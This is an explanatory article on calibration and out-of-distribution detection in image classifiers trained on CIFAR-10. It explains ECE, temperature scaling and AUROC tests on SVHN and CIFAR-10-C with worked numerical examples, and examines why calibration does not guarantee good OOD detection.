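# Are better-calibrated classifiers more robust to out-of-distribution inputs? The AUROC test on SVHN and CIFAR-10-C

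## Calibration, unfamiliar inputs and the two test sets

Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often its predictions are right. A classifier is calibrated at 80% confidence if about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with that confidence are correct. Several machine-learning papers have argued that a well-calibrated classifier should also be more robust to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than its training data. They train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then test it on SVHN, a set of house-number images, and CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially damaged CIFAR-10 photographs.

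Part of the difficulty is that researchers have used "robust" in two senses. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), a classifier is robust to corruption if it still names the right class after snow, blur or noise is added to the image. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) also uses the phrase "more robust to OoD data", but measures whether the classifier's uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. A network that labels a badly blurred ship "ship" with full confidence does very well on accuracy but fails to signal that the image is unusual. Flagging such inputs is usually called OOD detection, and it is clearest to reserve "robustness" for maintaining accuracy and calibration when the inputs shift.

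### From logits to confidence

A neural network that sorts images into ten classes ends its computation with ten numbers, one per class. These are the logits. They have no fixed scale and can be negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides the result by the sum over all ten classes:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

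Suppose a picture of a cat produces a logit of 5 for cat, 4 for dog, 2 for frog and 0 for each of the other seven classes. Softmax gives cat a probability of 0.68, dog 0.25, frog 0.03, and the remaining classes just under 0.005 each. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, here cat. Its confidence is that probability, 0.68, also called the maximum softmax probability.

Confidence ignores how the rest of the probability falls. Softmax entropy takes in all ten values:

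$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{10} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, about 2.30, when each of the ten classes has probability 0.1. For the cat picture it is 0.90. A second picture might also get 0.68 for cat, but with the remaining 0.32 spread evenly over the other nine classes instead of mostly on dog. Its confidence would be the same, but its entropy would be higher, at 1.32. Either confidence or entropy can serve as an uncertainty score. Mukhoti and colleagues use entropy, while the baseline method in Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treats a low maximum probability as the sign of an OOD input.

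### Measuring calibration

The standard definitions come from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes at that level is correct. Nobody can check this directly on a finite test set, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. The usual workaround is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. This gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

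$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *M* the number of bins and *B<sub>m</sub>* the set of predictions in bin *m*. The term acc is the share of those predictions that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Fifteen bins are common in practice. An invented case with 1,000 test images and three bins shows the arithmetic:

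| Confidence | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of images × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | 50 | 28% | 32% | 4 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 150 | 54% | 44% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Above 2/3 | 800 | 96% | 91% | 5 | 4.0 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 5.7 percentage points. Underconfidence raises the ECE just as overconfidence does, so the lowest bin adds to the total even though the classifier is right more often there than its confidence implies. Most of the error comes from the top bin, although its gap is only half that of the middle bin. Mukhoti and colleagues consider this a weakness of ECE, since most of a trained network's predictions fall in the highest bins. They also report a version whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions.

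A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. A network that gave every class a probability of 0.1 for every image would have an ECE of zero on the CIFAR-10 test set, because exactly a tenth of the images belong to each class, but it would be wrong nine times out of ten. ECE is also normally measured on in-distribution images, those from the same source as the training data. That measurement doesn't include the house numbers in SVHN or the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, so the claim that low ECE helps with such images needs separate evidence.

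Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident. Their five CIFAR-10 networks had ECEs between 3% and 5%, and the worst ECE on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was 16.5%. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were those trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence comes from the usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by pushing those probabilities closer to 1, so its confidence rises faster than its accuracy on new images.

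Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits of a trained network by one number, *T*, before the softmax. They chose *T* on held-out images so that the probabilities fit the true labels as well as possible. A *T* above 1 flattens the probabilities but keeps their order, so the predicted classes and accuracy don't change. With *T* = 2, the cat picture's confidence drops from 0.68 to 0.42 and its entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.74. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 4.6% to 0.83%. However, the method assumes that the held-out images and the test images come from the same distribution.

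### Two kinds of shift

An input can be unfamiliar because of covariate shift or semantic shift. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes between training and test, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given an input, does not. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on images of dogs on grass and then given one of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In semantic shift, inputs belong to classes absent from training, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given an image of a fox.

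Formal definitions of semantic shift vary slightly. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y|X), whereas *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting OOD images, and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) define it as a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels. The difference hardly matters for image classifiers, because all three definitions are meant to cover the arrival of new classes.

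The right response to a shifted input depends on the kind of shift. Tamang and colleagues describe two aims, generalising to shifted inputs and rejecting them. A cat-or-dog classifier has no correct label for a fox, so the best it can do is signal low confidence, but it should still label a dog in a raincoat "dog". *COOkeD* counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to classify them. By that convention, CIFAR-10-C would not be a test of OOD detection at all. Mukhoti and colleagues instead list it as an OOD dataset alongside SVHN. Both positions are defensible, since a very noisy photograph may well deserve a warning, but a good score for flagging CIFAR-10-C images is harder to interpret than a good score for flagging SVHN's house numbers.

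Researchers also grade semantic shift by how closely the new classes resemble the training classes, from near-OOD (most similar) to far-OOD (least similar). *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* describes near-OOD detection as generally harder, because the new classes overlap in meaning with the old ones. *COOkeD* adds that far-OOD datasets usually look different as well, which gives a detector a second clue. SVHN's house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 classes such as frogs and lorries in both meaning and appearance, so SVHN is far-OOD and relatively easy to detect.

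### The three datasets

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created CIFAR-10 in 2009. It has 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 of the images are for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. The images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection that groups at MIT and New York University built by searching the web for English nouns. The search terms served as rough labels but were very unreliable. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, wanted labels good enough for object recognition experiments, so he and his colleagues paid students to remove mislabelled images from each class. The students also rejected line drawings and any image with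 more than one prominent example of the object. The dataset is named after the project's funder, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The UCI Machine Learning Repository notes that 80 Million Tiny Images has since been retracted because images gathered from the web may contain sensitive material.

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) is a benchmark for reading digits in real photographs, which was much harder at the time than reading scanned or handwritten ones. Netzer, Wang and colleagues, a team from Google and Stanford, built it for *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011). Google also had a practical use for it, since reading house numbers by computer helps to place addresses correctly on a map. An automatic detector picked out likely house numbers from Street View images of cities in various countries, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk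 screened and transcribed them. The dataset contains over 600,000 labelled digits, of which 26,032 form the test set.

SVHN suits tests of OOD detection largely by accident. One of its two formats crops every digit to 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as a CIFAR-10 image, so a CIFAR-10 network can process it unchanged. The network must assign each digit to one of ten classes, such as airplane or frog, and none of them is correct. Its accuracy on SVHN is therefore meaningless, and only its uncertainty is of interest. By 2021, Berger and colleagues could treat CIFAR-10 against SVHN as a common computer-vision benchmark, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and all 26,032 SVHN test images.

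CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, was a robustness test from the start. Hendrycks and Dietterich released it in 2019 as a smaller companion to ImageNet-C, which applies the same treatment to the large ImageNet collection. Much of the research on robustness at the time dealt with adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly in order to fool one particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a measure of average performance under the ordinary damage that pictures suffer. They chose 15 types of corruption in four groups:

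- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse)
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness)
- digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression)

Each of the 15 corruption types comes in five severity levels, for 75 combinations. The images are for testing only, because a network's results on corruptions it was trained on wouldn't measure how it handles new ones.

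The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C do not change the true labels of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a picture of a horse with fog added is still labelled as a horse. This makes CIFAR-10-C the only one of the two OOD sets on which researchers can measure robustness as accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues instead used one of its 75 combinations of corruption and severity, Gaussian noise at the highest severity, and measured how well softmax entropy separated the noisy images from clean ones.

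### Where the claimed link appeared

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) had already linked calibration to unfamiliar inputs in *On Mixup Training*. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, for instance 70% cat and 30% ship. They found that it improved calibration and made networks less overconfident on unfamiliar images. For their detection test, they trained one network design on STL-10, another object-recognition dataset, and tested it on ImageNet classes absent from its training data and on random noise, but not on SVHN or CIFAR-10-C. Mixup raised the AUROC, a score for how reliably uncertainty ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones, from 80.6% to 83.3% on the unseen classes and from 73.3% to 95.9% on noise. Because mixup changes the whole training process, these results don't establish that better calibration caused better detection,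 or the reverse. Mukhoti and colleagues credit Thulasidasan and colleagues with the principle that a perfectly calibrated model should have low confidence whenever it is wrong, including on OOD inputs. They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested detection on SVHN and CIFAR-10-C, and reported that focal loss, a training objective that gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently, improved both calibration and detection. Later calibration papers reused the same two OOD sets.

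## How the AUROC test is run and what its score means

The AUROC test measures how well a classifier's uncertainty separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. It requires in-distribution images, OOD images and an uncertainty score for each image. It doesn't use the predicted classes, so a network can score well while labelling images wrongly.

### From entropies to an area

Mukhoti and colleagues trained each network on CIFAR-10 alone. They then computed the entropy of its softmax output for every image in the CIFAR-10 test set and the OOD set. An image is flagged as OOD if its entropy is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the OOD images but also flags more CIFAR-10 images by mistake.

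AUROC covers all thresholds rather than a single one. The experimenter lowers the threshold from the highest entropy to the lowest and, at each step, records the shares of OOD and in-distribution images above it. Plotting the first share against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under that curve. Mukhoti and colleagues' released code includes a notebook that draws the curve for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

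In an invented example of the arithmetic, four in-distribution images have entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and three OOD images have entropies of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2.

| Threshold | OOD images flagged | In-distribution images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.35 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

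The curve rises in steps, with a height of 1/3 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis, 2/3 over the next quarter and 1 over the remaining half. The area under it is therefore 1/12 + 2/12 + 6/12 = 9/12, or 75%.

Comparing the images in pairs gives the same number:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{out}} > u_{\text{in}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(u_{\text{out}} = u_{\text{in}})$$

Here *u*<sub>out</sub> is the uncertainty of a randomly chosen OOD image and *u*<sub>in</sub> that of a randomly chosen in-distribution image. The example has 12 pairs. The OOD image at 0.3 has higher entropy than two of the in-distribution images, the one at 0.8 has higher entropy than three, and the one at 1.2 has higher entropy than all four, so 9 of the 12 pairs are in the right order. The full CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets give about 260 million pairs.

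A score of 100% means that the network is more uncertain about every OOD image than about any in-distribution image. A network that gave all images the same entropy would tie on every pair and score 50%, the same as random guessing. A score below 50% means that the network tends to be more certain about OOD images than about in-distribution ones.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all seven entropies by 100 would make the network look almost certain about everything, but the AUROC would still be 75%. Calibration, however, depends on the actual size of the probabilities. Berger and colleagues point out that slight differences between the two sets are enough for a high AUROC, but anyone deploying the detector still has to pick a threshold, which is easier when the scores are well spread out.

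### AUROC and FPR95

Many papers also report FPR95, which measures performance at a single threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as the share of OOD images that a detector accepts as in-distribution when its threshold accepts 95% of the in-distribution images. A lower FPR95 is better. The example has only four in-distribution images, too few for exactly 95%, so the threshold must be 0.9 to accept all four. At that threshold the detector also accepts the OOD images at 0.3 and 0.8, so the FPR95 is 67%.

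FPR95 depends heavily on the few in-distribution images with the highest entropy. If the image at 0.9 had an entropy of 0.5 instead, FPR95 would halve to 33%, while AUROC would rise only from 75% to 83%. The two measures can also rank methods differently. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) compared several detectors on a CIFAR-10 network. ASH-S had a slightly better AUROC than DICE (82.9% versus 82.3%) but a much worse FPR95 (77.5% versus 57.9%).

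Papers also differ on which class counts as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that many later papers follow, treats OOD images as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In the small example, this FPR95 would be 50% rather than 67%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, which makes it easier to compare across papers.

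### A high score on SVHN

The ideal score on SVHN is 100%, since no CIFAR-10 label fits a house number. Ordinary networks already do fairly well. Berger and colleagues averaged an AUROC of 93.9% over three training runs, using only the maximum softmax probability.

It is less clear what the network is responding to, because a difference in style can be enough to pass this kind of test. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) built a score from the means and standard deviations of a network's first-layer activations, which mostly reflect image style and carry little information about content. With a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, this crude score averaged over 99.7% AUROC against six OOD datasets, more than any established detector they tried. They did not run this experiment on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but it is a good reason not to treat a high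 score on a far-OOD set as evidence that the network has detected new classes.

The AUROC also does not identify the kind of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared CIFAR-10 networks' scores for several kinds of OOD input, including flipped or adversarially altered CIFAR images, MNIST digits and pictures of butterflies. Each kind was easy to separate from normal test images, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily.

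### A high score on CIFAR-10-C

The labels of CIFAR-10-C images remain correct after the images are corrupted, so a higher AUROC is not necessarily better. A perfectly robust classifier, unaffected by noise, would have about the same entropies on noisy and clean images, and its AUROC would be close to 50%, the same as random guessing. A network that scores 85% might be appropriately uncertain about images it misclassifies, or it might just be sensitive to noise.

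One can reasonably defend Mukhoti and colleagues' use of the dataset on the principle that a calibrated network should be unsure whenever it is wrong. Networks do misclassify many corrupted images. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 96% on clean images to 70% on corrupted ones. A network that loses this much accuracy should become less confident, which should raise its AUROC above 50%.

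Suppose a network classifies 96% of clean images and 70% of corrupted images correctly, and gives one high entropy value to every image it gets wrong and one low value to every image it gets right. It would order a pair of one clean and one corrupted image correctly when it got the corrupted image wrong and the clean one right, which happens in 0.30 × 0.96, or 28.8%, of pairs. The two images would tie in another 68.4% of pairs, and each tie counts as half. The network's AUROC would therefore be 63%, even though its entropy perfectly separated its errors from its correct answers.

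Scores above 63% are not necessarily a fault. A real network cannot identify exactly which of its answers are wrong, so it may be sensible for its confidence to fall somewhat on all noisy images, including those it labels correctly. But the AUROC alone does not show whether the drop in confidence is sensible or excessive. Judging that requires the network's accuracy and confidence on the corrupted images.

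Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, designed a detector around this problem. It combines an estimate of the training data's distribution with a measure of how sensitive the network's output is to changes in each direction, so it responds mainly to shifts that affect the prediction. In their simplest test, a network predicts the difference between two numbers. Adding the same amount to both leaves the answer unchanged, and their score barely moves. Raising one and lowering the other causes large errors, and the score responds strongly. A score based only on how unusual the inputs are responds about equally to both shifts. They found a similar pattern with MNIST digits. Sliding a digit across the image affected neither accuracy nor their score, while rotating it lowered accuracy and raised the score. Even so, in their CIFAR-10-C benchmark they treat a higher AUROC as better whether or not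 a given corruption caused any mistakes.

A more radical answer is to redefine "OOD". In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) distinguish new-class detection, where an image is OOD if its class was absent from training, from failure detection, where it is OOD if the network labels it wrongly. Under failure detection, a noisy ship that the network calls "ship" counts as in-distribution, and a clean ship that it calls "truck" counts as OOD. This removes the ambiguity, because low confidence improves the score only where the network is wrong. It also changes the ranking of methods. According to the earlier studies they review, no modern detector beats maximum softmax probability at failure detection.

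Their own experiments suggest the worry about mere sensitivity is justified. They collected 31,807 images from 637 new classes that closely resemble ordinary ImageNet photographs in style, and compared them with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in unfamiliar styles. At a similar visual distance from the training images, newer detectors reacted more to the change of style than to the new classes. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the network's prediction, but it moved the image's rank by almost 40% under two detectors. Maximum softmax probability was less prone to this than the newer methods, which is somewhat reassuring for tests based on confidence or entropy.

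### Measuring covariate and concept shift separately

Tian and colleagues, by contrast, wanted a detector to respond to both semantic and covariate shift, including changes of style, because they thought confidence should fall whenever the distribution changes. They call semantic shift "concept shift." They used CIFAR-10-C to represent covariate shift and SVHN to represent both kinds. CIFAR-100 represents concept shift with little change of style, because its photographs look like those of CIFAR-10 but belong to other classes.

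Their method starts from how far the predicted probabilities are from being equal across all *M* classes. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are equal. They show that it always lies between *U* − ln *M* and *U*, where *U* is the largest logit minus the average logit. A small *U* therefore means high uncertainty. In the last layer of a network, each logit is the product of three things: the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the weight vector for that class, and the cosine of the angle between them. *U* can then be split into two factors:

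$$U = \underbrace{\lVert f\rVert}_{\text{length}}\;\underbrace{\Bigl(\max_j \lVert w_j\rVert\cos\phi_j - \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert w_i\rVert\cos\phi_i\Bigr)}_{\text{angle}}$$

Tian and colleagues use the length factor to score covariate shift because they expect a damaged image to activate the network more weakly. They use the angle factor to score concept shift because they expect an image of a new class to point less clearly towards any one known class. They also modified the network during training so that both factors would vary more with the input. The AUROCs below are percentages, averaged over five training runs on CIFAR-10.

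| Network and score | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, maximum softmax probability | 88.9 | 70.6 | 93.7 |
| Modified network, angle | 91.3 | 73.8 | 98.4 |
| Modified network, length | 89.1 | 76.8 | 99.4 |
| Modified network, *U* | 92.3 | 78.0 | 99.5 |

As the theory predicts, length does better on the corrupted images and angle on the new classes, but only by two or three points. The two factors overlap in what they detect. Length alone reaches 89.1% on CIFAR-100, which is supposed to involve little covariate shift, and in the ordinary network, angle detected motion-blurred images better than length did.

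They also tested gradual shifts. AUROC rose as motion blur became more severe. To test concept shift, they used word embeddings to divide CIFAR-100 into ten groups by how close its class names are in meaning to the CIFAR-10 class names. "Pickup truck", for example, is closer to "truck" than "sunflower" is. The more distant groups were easier to detect.

After training, Tian and colleagues calibrate the modified network by adjusting two small added layers, which neither the length nor the angle score uses. They note that this improves the probabilities without affecting OOD detection. Calibration can therefore change within a single trained network while every detection score in the lower three rows of the table stays the same.

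### Counting corrupted images as in-distribution

Yang, Zhou and Liu object to treating corrupted images as OOD because machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data. They proposed full-spectrum OOD detection, in which a detector has to flag new classes while accepting familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. In their CIFAR-10 benchmark, the in-distribution side includes the normal test images, CIFAR-10-C and 10,000 ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, while the OOD side includes CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD sets. Becoming uncertain about noisy images of horses lowers a network's score on this benchmark but would raise it in Mukhoti and colleagues' test.

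Scores are much lower under these rules. Maximum softmax probability averaged 71.6% on the two near-OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues got 88.0% with the same method and datasets when they counted only clean CIFAR-10 images as in-distribution. Both studies used the same 18-layer design, so the added in-distribution images probably account for most of the difference, although the networks came from separate training runs.

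Whether a dataset is OOD also depends on the classes the network has learned. In Yang, Zhou and Liu's MNIST benchmark, SVHN counts as in-distribution because a network trained on handwritten digits should also be able to read house numbers. Adding SVHN and another digit set to the in-distribution data lowered the AUROC of maximum softmax probability against notMNIST, a set of letters, from 88.8% to 32.5%. The network was usually more confident about the letters than about the in-distribution digits.

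Zhang and colleagues added full-spectrum tests for ImageNet, where most detectors' near-OOD AUROC dropped by more than ten points. They give two reasons not to flag corrupted images. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not treat a blurry dog as unknown. Also, a system that withholds its prediction whenever the detector flags an image discards correct answers on corrupted images.

The full-spectrum approach also has a weakness, because it assumes that the classifier can handle the corrupted images. In the ImageNet tests, a standard network's accuracy was only 54% on all the images counted as in-distribution, compared with 76% on the clean images alone. If the network accepted all of those images, nearly half of its labels would be wrong. A classifier can therefore score worse for being robust if corrupted images count as OOD, or for justified doubt if they count as in-distribution.

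*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by corrupting both sides equally, for instance by comparing noisy CIFAR-100 images with noisy SVHN images. Noise then no longer indicates which set an image belongs to, so the AUROC measures how well a detector can pick out new classes in corrupted images rather than how well it detects the noise.

### Choices that move the score

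Even when two papers both report "CIFAR-10 against SVHN and CIFAR-10-C", their numbers may not be comparable. The studies differ in what they count as OOD and how often they repeat the training:

| Study | Role of CIFAR-10-C | OOD datasets with new classes | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues | OOD (Gaussian noise, severity 5) | SVHN | One figure per network, no spread |
| Berger and colleagues | Not used | SVHN | 3 |
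| Tian and colleagues | OOD | CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet | 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not used | Six, in near and far groups | 3 |

The choice of uncertainty score is one reason AUROC results vary. Images that tie under maximum softmax probability can differ in entropy, like the two pictures in the previous section that both got 0.68 for cat. Since AUROC is calculated from how pairs of images are ranked, enough of these differences will change it.

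For CIFAR-10-C, the choice of corruption matters more. On Mukhoti and colleagues' single corruption, their two networks trained with cross-entropy loss scored 77.5% and 81.1%. Kozyra and Reinert averaged over all corruption types and got 61.2% with maximum softmax probability, with an FPR95 of 91.1%. Different networks and scores explain some of that gap, but some types of corruption are also much easier to detect than others. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) tested a generative model, which learns what normal images look like, on a corrupted subset of ImageNet. Its AUROC averaged 84.4% for changes in contrast but only 57.8% for changes in brightness, and more severe brightness changes were harder for it to detect. A result on one kind of noise at one severity is therefore weak evidence about the other 74 combinations in CIFAR-10-C.

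SVHN alone is also a narrow test of new classes. Zhang and colleagues use it as one of four far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, along with MNIST, Textures and Places365, and report near-OOD results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet separately. They removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because the images overlapped with CIFAR classes. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) follows the same protocol, with three separately trained networks.

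Some researchers instead restrict which in-distribution images they use. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compares OOD images only with test images that the network classified correctly, and separately measures how well misclassified in-distribution images are detected. This tends to raise AUROC, because misclassified images are often the most uncertain. If the in-distribution image at 0.9 in the small example were misclassified, leaving it out would raise AUROC from 75% to 89% without any change to the network.

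Two networks trained in the same way can score differently by chance. In Tian and colleagues' five runs, the ordinary network's score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points on SVHN and 0.6 on CIFAR-10-C, so a lead of a point or two on SVHN from a single run may be due to chance. Some methods vary far more, such as OpenGAN, a detector in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark that had a standard deviation of 15.5 points on the far-OOD sets. The network design can matter even more than the training loss under study. With ordinary cross-entropy loss, Mukhoti and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet scored 61.7% on SVHN and their Wide-ResNet scored 96.8%. They report only one figure for each, so we can't tell how much of that 35-point gap comes from the design and how much from an unlucky training run.

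## Theory: what calibration implies about unfamiliar inputs

The expectation that calibration should help with OOD inputs comes from a short argument:

1. A perfectly calibrated classifier has low confidence whenever it is wrong.
2. A classifier is wrong on OOD inputs.
3. So a perfectly calibrated classifier has low confidence on OOD inputs.

If its confidence on familiar inputs is high, uncertainty will then separate the two groups and the AUROC will be high.

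Mukhoti and colleagues give this argument in one sentence, as their reason for testing focal loss on SVHN and CIFAR-10-C. They credit Thulasidasan and colleagues, who put it slightly differently, writing that a network should indicate when it is likely to be wrong so that a person or a better classifier can take over. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to new classes when they test their training method, RefCal. All three papers use the argument to motivate experiments and don't prove it.

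### Where the argument breaks

The first step overstates what calibration means, because calibration makes confident errors rare but doesn't rule them out. If a calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions at 95% confidence, about 50 of them are wrong.

A weaker version of the step does hold. If a classifier is calibrated on a set of inputs, its average confidence on that set equals its accuracy, so low accuracy implies low average confidence. But this requires calibration on the OOD inputs themselves, and an ECE computed on the CIFAR-10 test set does not constrain the network's confidence on SVHN images.

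A classifier can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse, as two hypothetical classifiers show. Both label 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The "steady" classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on every image, including SVHN house numbers. The "overconfident" classifier has a confidence of 0.999 on every CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on every house number.

| | Steady | Overconfident |
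|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 95% | 95% |
| Confidence on CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| ECE on CIFAR-10 | 0 | 4.9 points |
| Confidence on SVHN | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| AUROC against SVHN | 50% | 100% |

The steady classifier is perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-10, but it gives every image the same confidence, so it can't distinguish house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The overconfident classifier is worse calibrated but detects every house number. It also gives each one a wrong label with almost complete confidence, which the AUROC doesn't penalise.

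Correcting the overconfident classifier's calibration would not change its AUROC of 100%. If the classifier spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes, dividing its logits by about 1.77 lowers its confidence to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on SVHN, which reduces its ECE to zero.

These cases rule out a logical link between calibration and OOD detection, but the two could still be linked in practice, because real networks don't give every image the same confidence. If better-calibrated networks tend to detect OOD inputs better, the reason must lie in how networks learn, and only experiments can establish that.

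Calibration doesn't guarantee OOD detection even when the OOD images are included in the calibration measurement. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets together contain 36,032 images. A classifier with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 labels 9,500 of them correctly, or 26.4%, since every prediction on SVHN counts as wrong. If it assigned a confidence of 0.264 to every image, it would be perfectly calibrated on the combined set but would have an AUROC of 50% for separating the two sets. To guarantee a higher AUROC, the classifier would have to be calibrated on each set separately.

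### Calibration on the OOD inputs themselves

The perfectly calibrated classifier in the argument cannot exist if SVHN counts among the inputs. A ten-class softmax always has a confidence of at least 0.1, because ten probabilities that sum to 1 can't all be lower than that, but its accuracy on SVHN's house numbers is zero. Even a network that gave all ten classes equal probability for every house number would be overconfident by 10 percentage points.

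*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong et al., 2020) avoids the problem by defining calibration separately for OOD inputs. It calls a classifier with *K* classes well calibrated on such inputs if it gives each class a probability of 1/*K*. This is a sensible target, and a classifier that met it while staying confident on familiar inputs would have a high AUROC. But low confidence on OOD inputs is then part of the definition of "calibrated", rather than a consequence of agreement between confidence and accuracy.

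Kong and colleagues also show that a high AUROC is poor evidence of calibration in their sense. In their example, two classifiers both have confidences of 0.90 and 0.95 on two in-distribution inputs. On two OOD inputs, the miscalibrated one has confidences of 0.80 and 0.85, and the well-calibrated one has 0.10 and 0.15. Both have an AUROC of 100%, but the miscalibrated classifier separates the OOD inputs from the in-distribution ones only with a threshold between 0.85 and 0.90, while any threshold between 0.15 and 0.90 works for the other.

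They propose a different score that takes the thresholds into account. At each confidence threshold up to 0.5, they flag inputs with lower confidence as OOD and compute the F1 score, which combines the share of OOD inputs caught with the share of flags that are correct. They then average the F1 scores over the thresholds. The miscalibrated classifier scores 0 and the well-calibrated one scores 0.773.

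Their experiments include a real counterpart to the constructed cases. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics and used film reviews as OOD inputs. One part of their method trains the model on texts blended slightly with other, randomly chosen texts. Another pushes it towards giving every topic equal probability on more heavily perturbed texts. The table gives their detection score on a scale of 0 to 100. They tuned the blending strength separately, so the second row shows the blending-only model with the lowest ECE.

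| Training | ECE | OOD detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.61% | 21.65 |
| Blending only | 4.43% | 38.00 |
| Perturbation penalty only | 7.98% | 55.40 |
| Both | 4.43% | 63.92 |

Directly discouraging confidence on strange inputs during training seems to matter most for detection here. The model trained with blending alone has the same ECE as the full method but a much lower detection score, and it detects OOD texts less well than the model trained with the penalty alone, which is worse calibrated. Blending and the penalty each improve both calibration and detection over ordinary fine-tuning, as we would expect if the two were linked.

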